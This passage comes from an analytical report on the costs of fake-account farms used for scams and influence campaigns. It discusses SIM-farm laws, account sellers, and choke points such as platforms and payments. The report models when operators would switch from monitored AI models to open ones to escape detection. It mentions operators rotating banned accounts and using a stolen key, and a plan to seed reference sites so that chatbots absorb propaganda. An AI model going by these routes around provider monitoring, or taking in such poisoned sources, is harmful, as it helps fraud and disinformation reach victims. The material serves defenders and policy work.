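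Sanctions evidently didn't end the Kremlin's relationship with SDA. The Moscow Times' *Russia Backs Disinfo Campaign to Aid Orbán's Re-Election Bid* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Kremlin had approved an SDA plan to support Hungary's prime minister before the country's April election. This was more than two years after the EU sanctioned the company. The Kremlin may think SDA's work succeeds, or it may think even a small chance of swaying an important vote is worth a few million dollars a year.

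### What engagement counts can miss

One reason to take these campaigns more seriously is that they place articles in real media. The African news articles from No Bell often carried the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he existed. The engagement figures for the operation's Facebook pages exclude readers of those articles. Their number is unknown, and estimating it would require traffic data from the news sites.

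Some campaigns may not need human readers at first, because a page with no visitors could still matter if a popular chatbot repeated its claims. A Bloomberg report carried by Jewish World Review describes SDA's plans for reference sites resembling Wikipedia, which were meant to influence AI chatbots as well as people. According to the planning file Khodorkovsky published, the German database already held over 200,000 pages, and staff were to edit 100 articles a month and "train" six AI platforms on them. Researchers can test whether this works by asking chatbots about the subjects SDA edited and checking which sites they cite. By itself, the number of pages is another measure of output.

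A few very successful posts can also outweigh thousands of failures. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* found an X post about the hoax with around 1.5 million views. If 10,000 other posts got 57 views each, they would total 570,000 views. A sample that missed the one success would badly underestimate the campaign's reach, so analysts should look for the most viewed posts as well as taking a random sample.

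View counts can also mislead, because anyone can buy views. At the price NATO's researchers paid for fake views on X, 1.5 million would cost less than €100. There is no evidence that anyone bought views for the hoax, but an analyst should check whether replies and shares from established accounts are in proportion to the view count before treating it as a measure of audience.

AI could also make each message more persuasive, as the WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues suggests. But those volunteers had agreed to talk, whereas an influence campaign must first get a stranger's attention. More persuasive text therefore helps most when an operator already has an audience. Suppose one reader in 100 changes their mind after reading a post. A post with 150,000 views would change 1,500 minds, while one with 57 views would probably change none. Tripling the persuasiveness of the text would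 raise those numbers to 4,500 and about two.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, warns that coordinated AI personas could get around this limit by joining existing communities and creating a false impression of consensus. People might change their views, or keep quiet, after seeing the same opinion from many apparent neighbours, even if no single post persuaded anyone or attracted many replies. To detect this effect, researchers would have to survey community members about what they think other people believe. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure a campaign that has already changed opinion.

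Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, are the main evidence that somebody is trying to build such a system. According to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy publicly advertises data analysis but privately claims that it can shape opinion for the Chinese government by targeting individual users. The Record contrasts this with the stock photos and repeated slogans of Chinese campaigns in 2019. Defense One (2025) cites researchers who say GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls the company.

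Brett Benson, one of the researchers who revealed the documents, said in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) that cost, scale and human labour no longer limit propaganda. The documents are better evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of its results, because a contractor's private claims may be as optimistic as SDA's forecasts. The Chinese campaigns that OpenAI found over the following year still had trouble reaching anyone, although a more capable campaign could have escaped notice, since clumsy ones are easier to catch.

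## Adding up the costs and finding the choke points

An analyst who knows what a farm pays for accounts, phones, staff and software can add up these costs to get the monthly cost of keeping one account live. The total shows how much a rise in the price of one input would hurt the farm. To find a choke point, the analyst also needs to know how quickly the farm could replace that input.

### The monthly cost of an account

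A live account costs, per month:

*P*/*L* + *D* + *W*/*N* + *M* × *k*

Here *P* is the account's purchase price, *L* is its life in months, and *D* is its share of the cost of a phone and connection. *W* is the monthly cost of a worker, and *N* is the number of accounts that worker runs. *M* is the number of messages the account sends per month, and *k* is the cost of each message, mainly for the AI model. *k* excludes the wages of whoever writes the messages because *W*/*N* already includes them.

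A fraud farm's monthly return per account is *V* × *A*, where *V* is the number of payers per account each month and *A* is the amount the farm keeps from each payer after laundering. If several accounts worked on the same victim, each account's *V* should include only a fraction of that payer.

Advertising, buildings, guards and bribes are shared costs. An analyst can add them to the farm's total or divide them among the live accounts.

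The purchase price should be what the farm pays, which may be less than the price of a verification code. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, model a farm that uses one phone number to open several accounts on the same platform. Using 2013 and 2014 prices, they compare a 14-cent code, which opens one account, with a SIM card that costs 14 to 42 cents and opens five. Each account also needs an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which together cost 0.57 cents.

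An account opened with a code therefore costs 14.57 cents. With a 42-cent SIM card it costs 42 ÷ 5 + 0.57, or about 9 cents, and with a 14-cent card it costs 3.4 cents. Assuming one code per account would overstate the farm's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Recent American and British code prices, combined with the same old SIM prices, give a similar range of 1.2 to 4.3.

### A budget for long conversations

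The cheap case below is a compound with captive workers and its own phones. The expensive case is a team that pays its staff and rents its equipment.

| Monthly cost per account | Cheap case | Expensive case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | $1 ÷ 3 months = $0.33 | $20 ÷ 1 month = $20.00 | Prices of a WhatsApp code and an aged account; lifespans assumed |
| Phone and connection | $4.58 ÷ 7 accounts = $0.65 | $51.20 ÷ 7 accounts = $7.31 | HUMAN Security's prices; two-year phone life and accounts per phone assumed |
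| Labour | $400 ÷ 36 accounts = $11.11 | $1,000 ÷ 10 accounts = $100.00 | Assumed |
| Messages | 800 × 0.1 cents = $0.80 | 1,440 × 1 cent = $14.40 | Assumes each worker sends one a minute, for 16 or 8 hours a day; cost per message assumed |
| Total | About $13 | About $142 | |

Labour is 86 per cent of the total cost in the cheap case and 71 per cent in the expensive one. The figure of 36 accounts per worker is a guess based on Gressel and colleagues, who describe compound workers managing dozens of conversations at once.

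If each victim pays $300, the average implied by Date Bait's figures, and launderers take a fifth, the farm keeps $240. One payer a month then covers 18 accounts in the cheap case, while in the expensive case the farm needs a payer from every account about every seven weeks. At the $72,000 average loss in the Brooklyn case, one payer a month would cover more than 400 accounts even at the higher cost. These comparisons leave out guards, rent and advertising, so the real break-even points are higher.

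Elizen and colleagues priced a rented farm in which labour is a much smaller share of the cost. The monthly total of $2,970 includes $1,200 for cloud phones, $600 for a service that engages with users automatically, $500 for general AI use, and only $480 for human chatters. Phones are the largest item because software handles most of the conversation. If an analyst finds a farm that works this way, accounts per phone will matter more than accounts per worker.

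### A budget for short posts

An influence farm that only posts can run more accounts per phone and per worker.

| Monthly cost per account | Cheap case | Expensive case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | $0.10 ÷ 3 months = $0.03 | $1.24 ÷ half a month = $2.48 | Average Instagram code, and an American Facebook account from an unreliable vendor; lifespans assumed |
| Phone and connection | $4.58 ÷ 61 accounts = $0.08 | $51.20 ÷ 30 accounts = $1.71 | HUMAN Security's prices; Prince Group's ratio in the cheap case, 30 accounts assumed in the other |
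| Labour | $340 ÷ 100 accounts = $3.40 | $440 ÷ 10 accounts = $44.00 | Cyber Front Z's pay; accounts per worker assumed |
| Messages | 600 × 0.1 cents = $0.60 | 600 × 1 cent = $6.00 | 20 posts a day, as in the Argentine campaign; cost per post assumed |
| Total | About $4 | About $54 | |

Labour is again the largest cost, at just over 80 per cent in both cases. In the expensive case, staff write the posts themselves and use a model only to polish or translate them.

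A campaign that buys its audience can spend more on advertising than on everything in the table, as Doppelganger probably did. If each account posted 600 comments, 100 accounts could have posted all the comments planned for France and Germany. Even at $54 each, those accounts would have cost $5,400 a month, about a quarter of what the campaign spent on Facebook advertisements.

### Changing one input at a time

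If verification codes make up 2 per cent of a farm's costs and their price rises tenfold, its total costs rise by 18 per cent (nine times 2 per cent). For any input, the rise in total costs is the input's share of the total multiplied by the proportional increase in its price. The next table applies this to both budgets, with the range covering the cheap and expensive cases.

| Change | Added to fraud costs | Added to influence costs |
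|---|---|---|
| Account price rises tenfold | 23–127% | 7–41% |
| Account life halves | 3–14% | 1–5% |
| Phone and connection costs double | 5% | 2–3% |
| Each worker runs half as many accounts | 71–86% | 81–83% |
| Cost per message rises tenfold | 56–91% | 100–131% |

The last row is an upper limit, because a farm facing a tenfold rise in model prices would probably switch to a free model or go back to writing by hand.

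Halving account life raises the farm's costs only slightly in this table, by exactly as much as doubling the price of accounts would. But the table leaves out the farm's return, and a farm that loses an account may also lose the conversations on it.

Suppose a scam takes a month of conversation, and losing the account ends it. If a platform removes the same share of accounts every day, the share that survives the month is *e* to the power of −1/*L*, where *L* is the average account life in months. With an average life of three months, 72 per cent survive. If the average life is halved, 51 per cent survive, so the farm's revenue falls by 28 per cent. If each account in the cheap fraud case had been bringing in $50 a month, its profit would fall from $37 to about $23. A tenfold rise in the price of codes would instead reduce the profit from $37 to $34.

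The effect depends on which account the farm loses. Elizen and colleagues set up profiles on dating apps and found that scammers almost always began by trying to move the conversation to a messaging app. Once the target has moved, the farm can lose the dating profile without losing the target, so the formula should use the lifespan of the messaging account.

For influence farms, the equivalent loss is reach. VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, which summarises the Two Six Technologies study, reports that a typical fake account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. At that rate, an account that posts 600 times a month would get 12 to 200 engagements, each costing 2 to 34 cents in the cheap case. Halving the account's reach would double the cost per engagement, while a tenfold rise in code prices would add only 7 per cent.

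A few accounts may provide much of the reach. The study found an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers and 17 to 22 engagements per post. One post from such an account got as much engagement as 50 to 1,100 ordinary posts. Removing those few accounts could therefore hurt the operators more than removing hundreds that get almost no engagement.

### When the account price matters most

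These results reverse for a farm that loses its accounts quickly. In *Twitter Newcomers*, Cola contrasts advanced accounts, which are built to get past Twitter's filters and cost a lot to operate, with simple, short-lived ones. Suppose a farm buys American codes at 26 cents each and its accounts last two days. Keeping one account live then takes 15 codes a month, which cost $3.90. If one worker on $400 a month runs 1,000 accounts through software and the text is copied, labour adds 40 cents per account and phones add about 8 cents.

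Accounts now make up 89 per cent of the farm's total costs. A tenfold rise in account prices would multiply the total by nine, and halving account life would nearly double it.

An analyst can easily misjudge how much the price of phone numbers affects the total cost. HUMAN's budget includes only one phone number for 25 phones. That number accounts for 1.7 per cent of the total, so a tenfold rise in its price would add about 15 per cent. If every phone had its own number, phone numbers would account for 30 per cent of the total, and the same price rise would add 270 per cent.

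Strict identity checks could have a similar effect. *SoK* (2023) roughly estimates the cost of a fake identity document at $200. If every account in the cheap fraud case needed one and still lasted three months, the monthly cost per account would rise from 33 cents to $67, about five times all the other costs combined.

For farms that buy accounts with an audience, costs also depend on the price of each account and how long it lasts. Beluri and colleagues found median asking prices of $298 for Instagram accounts and $755 for TikTok accounts. A $755 account costs about $63 a month if it lasts a year, but $755 if it lasts only a month.

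### How spam researchers found a bottleneck

Cost shares don't show whether a farm can replace what it loses. Researchers on email spam worked out a way to study this.

Stefan Savage's group at the University of California, San Diego had been collecting spam and following its links. In ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), Savage recalled that more than a gigabit of traffic per second suddenly hit the group's machine. The people running the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had begun to profile visitors.

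In the 2011 paper *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the spam business from advertisement to delivery of the goods. They gathered almost a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and concentrated on sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. For each site, they recorded which company had registered the web address and which companies hosted it. They also placed more than 100 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each, to see which banks took the money.

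Only 13 banks appeared in the transaction records for 76 purchases. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods, measured by the volume of spam advertising them. The percentage might be different if measured by sales, since some sellers probably sent more spam per sale than others.

Web addresses were also concentrated, with a single Russian registrar, NauNet, handling almost 40 per cent of them. But spammers could easily switch, since there were about 900 accredited registrars for the main international domains and a new address could cost less than a dollar. Hosting was even easier to replace because thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers were available.

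Replacing a bank was much harder. A shop needs a merchant account to take cards, and opening one took days or weeks. The researchers found no payment company that would provide one in under five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the study, and only one new bank appeared in that time. Many sellers still used the same bank, and most of those that had switched had moved to another bank already on the list.

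Levchenko and colleagues defined the impact of an intervention as the cost of replacing the lost resource plus the revenue lost in the meantime. They argued that defenders should weigh this against the cost of intervening. At Date Bait's claimed takings of about $3,000 a day, losing an input would cost the farm $125 in revenue if the loss lasted an hour and $15,000 if it lasted five days. Some of that revenue might only be delayed, if victims were still willing to pay.

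### Testing each input

A choke point has few suppliers, is slow to replace and has a large effect on profit. A good target should also be one that defenders can restrict with little harm to honest users.

Counting suppliers can overstate dependence on an input that is free to copy. Elizen and colleagues describe Auto.js as the standard tool for automating the phones in a farm, but developers freely copy and adapt this kind of software, so removing one version would achieve little.

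Maleki and colleagues show why harm to honest users needs to be tested separately. In their example, a farm opens 60 accounts with 42-cent SIM cards, while an honest user buys one 14-cent code. Raising the price of codes by a cent costs only the honest user more, while limiting each number to three accounts affects only the farm, raising its bill from $5.38 to $8.74. The example exaggerates the harm from a price rise, because most honest users already have a phone number and wouldn't buy a code. The model also leaves out the harm a limit does, for instance to a person who keeps several accounts for good reasons.

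The table applies the tests to ten inputs. The answers are judgements, and some rest on thin evidence.

| Input | Few suppliers? | Slow to replace? | Large effect on profit? | Low harm to honest users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | No, except perhaps in countries with strict SIM rules | Only if the farm needs local numbers | Only if accounts die quickly | Yes, for a limit on accounts per number |
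| Accounts | No | Only those with a history or audience | Usually small | Yes, if platforms target sellers |
| Proxies | Unclear | Probably not | No | Yes, where providers hijack devices |
| Devices | No | No | No | No, most have ordinary uses |
| AI models | Few for the best, but many free ones | No | Yes, where software has replaced staff | Yes, for bans on known scammers |
| Advertising | Yes | Partly, since farms can buy ready-made advertising accounts | Yes, for farms that buy their audience | Mixed, as checks delay small businesses |
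| Platforms | Yes | Yes, for followers and conversations | Yes | Mixed, because of wrongful removals |
| Payments | Unclear | Yes for card payments, less clear for cryptocurrency | Yes | Mixed, as banks may block honest payments |
| Premises | Unclear | Yes for a compound, no for a small team | Yes for a compound | Yes, but raids can endanger workers |
| Labour | No | Weeks, probably | Yes | Workers are often victims themselves |

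Labour is the largest cost in both budgets, but it isn't an effective choke point because recruiters can draw on many countries. Freeing captive workers would impose a cost on their employer, but there are better reasons to free them.

It is harder to say whether phone numbers are a choke point. Jon Roozenbeek of the Cambridge price study describes the need for a number and SIM hardware as one. Nearly every farm needs numbers, but according to the University of Cambridge, vendors keep millions of codes available for the United States and Britain. After Russian numbers were withdrawn, vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries, which would suit a farm posting on Facebook. A farm that needs Japanese numbers for WhatsApp would have far fewer options, so numbers may be a choke point for it even if they are a minor expense for the Facebook farm.

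Platforms pass more of the tests for a choke point than any other input. A farm can open an account on another platform, but it can't take its audience with it. Platforms could also do much more. Beluri and colleagues found that platforms had acted on only 19.7 per cent of the fraudulent accounts the study identified.

Farms find it harder to replace lost inputs when several are targeted at once. *Meta, Starlink and Microsoft team up with the FBI* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports an operation that removed more than 1.4 million accounts linked to scam networks, seized millions in cryptocurrency and led to 63 arrests. The operation involved Starlink, which sells satellite internet, as well as the platforms. A farm can use its savings to buy new accounts, or its accounts to earn back lost savings, but it can do neither if it loses both.

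Payments might be an even better target, but nobody has shown that a few banks or exchanges handle most of the money from persona fraud. The spam shops sold goods to willing customers and wanted ordinary card payments. Scammers can instead talk a victim through a bank transfer or a cryptocurrency purchase, which gives them more ways to get paid.

Sellers of fake engagement also have alternative ways to take payment. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* found that buyers could easily pay with Visa and Apple Pay. In the 2025 edition, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that sellers relied mainly on cryptocurrency. They traced customers' money into wallets run by payment processors such as Cryptomus and Heleket. If most sellers use the same few processors, these could be a choke point, but the researchers bought from only ten providers.

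In some scams, the payer is easier to identify. On one dating app, an account called "Lisa" sent HUMAN's researchers a link to a legitimate trading platform. The link contained an affiliate code, which earns its owner a commission when a new customer deposits money. According to Elizen and colleagues, such commissions are often 50 to 80 per cent of the deposit. The platform could stop this income by cancelling the code and withholding the commission, but the scammer could then apply for another code or join another platform's scheme.

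Investigators could repeat the spam study for persona fraud by collecting the account numbers and wallet addresses that scammers give to victims, then counting the banks, exchanges and processors that handle the payments. They would need to check again a few months later, as Levchenko and colleagues did, to see whether the farms had found new banks, exchanges or processors.

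## Restricting the supply of accounts and AI models

Most attempts to cut off a farm's supplies begin with phone numbers, because nearly every farm needs them and governments already regulate them. To restrict other supplies, Microsoft has sued a seller of fake accounts, Google has disrupted a proxy network, and AI companies ban users who break their rules. The effect of each measure depends largely on what the farm can use instead.

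### Banning SIM farms

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm, defined as a device that can use five or more SIM cards, at once or in turn, to make calls or to send or receive messages. Anyone who has one must prove a good reason, such as running a phone network or tracking freight. Suppliers must check the buyer's reason and record the buyer's name and address. The only penalty is a fine, which is unlimited in England and Wales and up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

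The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* leaves the ban's start date to regulations, and the government had planned to wait six months, until late October. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, saying in early November that the ban "is now in force". The University of Cambridge dated the law to April 2025, but it was still a bill then. An analyst looking for the ban's effect on British code prices should start from autumn 2026.

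British politicians have mostly discussed SIM farms as a source of scam texts. Persona farms use them mainly to receive verification codes, which the ban's definition of a SIM farm also covers. But the definition applies only to removable SIM cards unless ministers extend it. Mobile UK, which represents the phone networks, wanted it to include eSIMs (SIMs built into a phone) and software that does the same job, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025). Unless a court treats a whole rack of phones as one device, the ban may also miss phone farms, because each phone holds only one or two cards.

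A farm can also keep its SIM boxes abroad, because British SIM cards don't have to be in Britain to receive codes. The SIMCARTEL service, for example, used equipment in Latvia to rent out numbers from more than 80 countries.

Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, has seized a lot of equipment from SIM farms but made few arrests. HSToday's *ICE HSI Dismantles ‘SIM Farms’ in Nationwide Cyber Fraud Crackdown* describes the agency's raids in six states between 22 June and 10 July 2026. Since 2024 the agency has disrupted 68 SIM farms and seized more than 500,000 SIM cards, 1,900 SIM boxes and $700,000. It has made one criminal arrest and 11 administrative arrests, which are usually for immigration violations.

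The agency seized about 260 cards per box, compared with 33 in Latvia. Many of the cards were probably spares or could no longer be used to sell codes, and losing a used-up card costs the owner nothing. If new cards cost $4 each, replacing all 500,000 would cost $2 million, or about $29,000 per farm. An owner who is still free may well be able to afford that.

These farms mainly sent scam texts and calls. Boxes like theirs can also receive codes, but there is no evidence that the farms used them that way, so the seizures may have had little effect on the supply of accounts. HSToday also cites a Federal Trade Commission estimate that SIM farms cost Americans $15 million a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the internet-crime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so the estimate probably covers only a narrow kind of fraud.

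Russia is restricting both SIM boxes and SIM cards. Private individuals will be barred from buying SIM boxes starting in about February 2027, according to CNews' *Мошенникам не дадут SIM-боксы, даже если очень попросят* (2026). Udinmwen's *Anti-Fraud 3.0 introduces stricter mobile SIM controls in Russia* (2026) reports on plans that could put half of the country's SIM sellers out of business. Neither measure would necessarily stop vendors in Russia from selling foreign numbers, which they kept selling after Russian numbers were withdrawn in 2025.

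### Making every customer show identification

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed stricter identity checks for new and renewing phone customers in *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026). Under the proposal, providers might have to verify a customer's name, address, government ID and alternative phone number before starting service. The rules could reach prepaid phones, SIM cards sold through third parties and accounts activated in bulk, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive KYC obligations for originating providers* (2026).

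The average code costs $4.93 in Japan, which requires photo identification, and 26 cents in the United States. This suggests what such rules could do, though expensive SIM cards explain some of the difference. The table uses the budgets in the previous section to show what would happen to three kinds of farm if they paid the Japanese price for every code.

| Farm | Monthly cost per account now | At $4.93 per code |
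|---|---|---|
| Long conversations, cheap case | $12.89 | $14.20 |
| Short posts, cheap case | $4.11 | $5.72 |
| Automated posts from accounts that last two days | $4.38 | $74.43 |

The price rise would ruin the farm with two-day accounts, but a romance-scam farm would pay only 10 per cent more. Even the farm with two-day accounts could avoid the increase by buying codes from a cheaper country, unless it needed local numbers.

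Honest customers can't avoid the checks so easily. NWIDA's *Proposal Could End Anonymous Prepaid Wireless Service* concludes that the FCC's plan would effectively end anonymous prepaid phones in the United States. Privacy advocates, domestic violence organisations and some phone companies oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *FCC Proposal to End Anonymous Prepaid Phones Sparks Privacy Backlash* (2026). Someone hiding from a violent partner has good reason to want a number not linked to their name. Requiring an address and a second phone number would also be hardest on people who have neither.

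Phone companies would also have to store the information. PolicyRisk's *FCC Wants Phone Companies to Verify Every Customer* says the FCC proposed that they keep records for four years after a customer leaves. Anyone who stole those records would have the names, addresses and ID numbers needed to use other people's identities, as North Korean IT workers do.

A forged document can also support many accounts. *SoK* roughly estimated the cost of one at $200. If a farm uses the document to register one SIM card, and uses that card on 160 services, the document adds $1.25 to the cost of each account. If the farm can register ten cards with it, the document adds only 12.5 cents per account. Identity checks would therefore raise a farm's costs much less if there were no limit on cards per person.

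Limits on bulk purchases would target farms better, because few honest customers need dozens of SIM cards. The FCC asked how to handle bulk SIM sales and SIM boxes, and whether high-volume callers should face stricter checks. It also considered tighter rules for companies that resell phone numbers, according to Wiley Connect's *FCC Targets Illegal Robocalls with Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). Those rules might affect the virtual numbers that some code vendors use, though many platforms already block such numbers.

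Limits on sending texts would do much less, because a card used to open accounts mostly receives messages. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, now requires networks to limit the volume of messages from pay-as-you-go cards, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. This should make it harder to send thousands of scam texts. Bulk limits and controls on SIM boxes look like a better trade-off than making everyone show identification, although farms could still turn to foreign numbers.

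### Suing account sellers and disrupting proxies

A farm that buys finished accounts doesn't need its own SIM cards, but its supplier may be easier to find. In December 2023 Microsoft announced a court order against a group it calls Storm-1152, which had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. That is 15 times as many as investigators traced to SIMCARTEL. The group also sold tools for getting past CAPTCHAs. Microsoft identified three people in Vietnam as the group's leaders.

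Microsoft used a civil lawsuit in New York, so it could act against the group's American infrastructure and websites without waiting for arrests. But the sellers still had their skills and probably many of their customers. They set up new infrastructure, and Microsoft went back to court in 2024. Even at 1 cent per account, their sales would have come to $7.5 million, enough to pay for many new websites.

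Repeated lawsuits can still be worthwhile if each one disrupts a seller's business for weeks. Farms that depend on the seller may have to pay more or accept worse accounts in the meantime. This will usually have little effect on a farm's total costs, as with phone numbers, unless its accounts stop working quickly.

In January 2026, Google moved similarly against IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. It used legal action to take down domains used to control the devices carrying the traffic, and said it had cut the number of available devices by millions. Google also found that the people behind IPIDEA controlled several proxy brands that looked independent. Counting brands can therefore make the market seem more competitive than it is, and one disruption may affect customers of several apparent rivals.

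If proxy prices rose tenfold, costs would rise by about 25 per cent in the cheap fraud budget and 9 per cent in the cheap influence budget. Farms would probably switch to another network before paying that much. The action would still benefit households whose devices had been carrying strangers' traffic without their knowledge.

### What a ban from an AI model costs

When OpenAI or Anthropic bans a farm's account, the farm can often regain access to the model. Anthropic found that one criminal group used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and the Bangladeshi news operation rotated 29 Claude accounts.

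Musser calculated when this inconvenience would make an influence operation switch to an open model, which it can run without supervision. The calculation adds the expected cost of being caught to the cost per post given earlier.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Cost of getting back in after each detection | 1.25 hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 |
| λ | Chance that the company detects the operator from any one draft | To be found |
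| *p*₁ | Share of the monitored model's drafts that are usable | 0.75 |
| *p*₂ | Share of the open model's drafts that are usable | 0.675, or 90 per cent of *p*₁ |
| *w*/(α*L*) + *IC* | Cost of producing and checking one draft | 7.1 cents |

The symbols in the last row mean the same as in the earlier formula for the cost of a post. Musser assumes that both models cost the same to run.

Each draft from the monitored model also carries an expected penalty of *P*λ. Dividing by the share of usable drafts gives the cost per post, so the operator prefers the monitored model as long as:

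(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC* + *P*λ)/*p*₁ < (*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*)/*p*₂

Multiplying both sides by *p*₁ and subtracting the cost of a draft gives:

*P*λ < (*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂

The left side is the expected penalty per draft. The right side is how much the better model saves per draft by producing fewer unusable ones. In the example, the saving is 7.1 cents × 0.075/0.675, or about 0.79 cents. Dividing by $6.84 gives a detection rate of 0.115 per cent, so the operator should switch if the company catches it more than about once in every 870 drafts.

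Musser's simulation draws the inputs at random from their full ranges and gives a switching point of roughly 0.2 per cent, or once in 500 drafts. This figure is higher because it averages over cases in which workers check drafts slowly or regaining access takes little time.

The switching point also limits how much monitoring can cost the operator. Ten million usable posts would require about 13.3 million drafts from the monitored model. At a detection rate of 0.115 per cent, the company would catch the operator about 15,300 times, costing it around $105,000, or about 1 cent per usable post. A higher detection rate wouldn't raise this cost, because the operator would switch to the open model.

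| What the operator can use instead | Detection rate that makes it switch | Most that monitoring can add over ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Only handwriting, if 75 per cent of the model's drafts are usable | About 4 per cent | About $3 million |
| An open model 90 per cent as good | About 0.2 per cent | Less than $250,000 |
| An open model that is just as good | Any rate above zero | Nothing |

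The table uses Musser's simulation, except for the last row, which follows from the formula. The limit of $250,000 assumes that more than half of each model's drafts are usable. Musser also gives a maximum of $740,000 for models whose drafts are usable 75 and 70 per cent of the time. That seems to be an error, because the open model in that case is 93 per cent as good as the other, so monitoring should cost the operator less than in the 90 per cent case. With the example's inputs, the formula gives about $68,000.

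Actual detection rates may be far below the switching point. The Chinese dating-app studio sent 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. If each message had carried a 0.115 per cent chance of detection, the studio would have lost access about 190 times a day. Its resellers may have replaced some lost accounts, but the studio could hardly have run a chat service with that many interruptions.

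### What open models change

Musser wrote in 2023, when open models were weaker. By 2026 groups in Iran, China and Israel had used open models to run fake accounts, and IntelEye had built its commenting agents on DeepSeek. These cases don't show how many usable posts the models produce, but short political comments are easy to write, so open models probably produce nearly as many usable ones as monitored models do.

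If the open model is 98 per cent as good as the monitored one, the switching point falls to about one detection in 4,700 drafts. Monitoring could then add at most about $15,000 to the cost of ten million posts, assuming nearly all the monitored model's drafts are usable. For short posts, the threat of a ban should therefore barely affect the budget of a large operation that can run its own model.

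Refusals can remove the monitored model's advantage even without a ban. If the model normally produces 75 usable drafts out of 100 but refuses one request in ten, the number falls to 67.5, the same as for the open model in Musser's example. Operators may be able to reword many of the refused requests, but that also takes time. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead without it.

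Monitoring could matter more for harder work. If an open model were only half as reliable as a monitored one at a task, the operator would tolerate a detection rate of about 1 per cent before switching to the open model. The gap between models may be larger for keeping a persona consistent through weeks of conversation, or running many accounts without supervision, than for writing a slogan. An analyst should therefore test both models on the farm's actual tasks instead of relying on a general ranking.

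Small operations also have less reason to switch, because setting up an open model takes money and skill. Musser considers an operator who spends $600 adapting an open model to perform as well as a monitored one. If the monitored model's owner detects one draft in 1,000, the open model becomes cheaper after about 130,000 posts. A farm with 100 accounts, each posting 20 times a day, would post that many in just over two months, but one person running a few accounts might never do so.

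### Why some operators stay, and what they give away

Many operators still choose models that American companies monitor. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes state propaganda institutions and other suspected state-backed groups that could presumably have afforded to run their own models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, so access to the best available model can't be the only reason operators chose them.

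Convenience is a likely reason. Musser points out that propagandists may choose a tool that is easy to use over a cheaper one. Russian operators were slow to adopt deepfakes despite predictions of widespread use, and AI images became common only after simple image generators appeared. An employee who wants a report translated by this afternoon may open ChatGPT even if the office has its own model.

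OpenAI found that operators may choose different AI models for different steps in their work. A ban by one company then removes only one of their tools, and that company sees only part of the operation.

Seeing even part of an operation can be valuable. OpenAI learned of a Chinese province's 300 operators because one user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Finding that user would have been worthwhile even if the operation had lost only an hour's work to the ban. The number of accounts an AI company bans is a poor measure of what its investigators achieve, because accounts vary in how much they reveal, from nothing to a whole organisation.

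Investigators learn more when AI companies and social media platforms share information, because AI companies see a farm's drafts and platforms see the accounts that publish them. OpenAI connected one Rybar-linked user's drafts to six accounts on X by matching text. A platform with that lead could look for other accounts on the same devices. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

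According to Jackson, the British phone company VodafoneThree developed a way to spot suspected SIM farms and passed its findings to the National Crime Agency and City of London Police. A police unit funded by the banking industry then investigated, and the case has led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. The victims had given up those details in response to scam texts, so this wasn't a persona farm, but a platform or an AI company could prompt a police investigation in the same way.

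Sharing leads can also make a ban much more expensive for the operator. If an AI company's tip causes an operator to lose 200 social media accounts, replacing them would take about 33 hours and $20 in verification codes. At the wage in Musser's example, the cost of each detection would rise from about $7 to $209. Switching to an open model that is 90 per cent as good would then be cheaper if the chance of detection is more than about one in 27,000 drafts.

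If a banned operator switches to a model run elsewhere, the AI company can no longer see the operator's drafts. The company could delay the ban and keep watching, but the operator would keep using the company's model in the meantime. Delay makes most sense when the operator is still revealing new accounts or clients and nobody is losing money. If the operator is running a romance scam, another week of watching could cost a victim their savings.

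## Acting on platforms, payments and scam compounds

A farm that can replace its phone numbers and AI models within days still needs a platform to carry its messages, a way to collect money and, if it employs hundreds of people, a building. These are harder to replace, but the companies and officials who control them may lose money by cutting a farm off.

### What a platform can change

Platforms stop most fake accounts at sign-up. For the rest, they can link accounts from the same farm, limit how many people each account reaches, restrict messages to strangers, and refuse advertisements.

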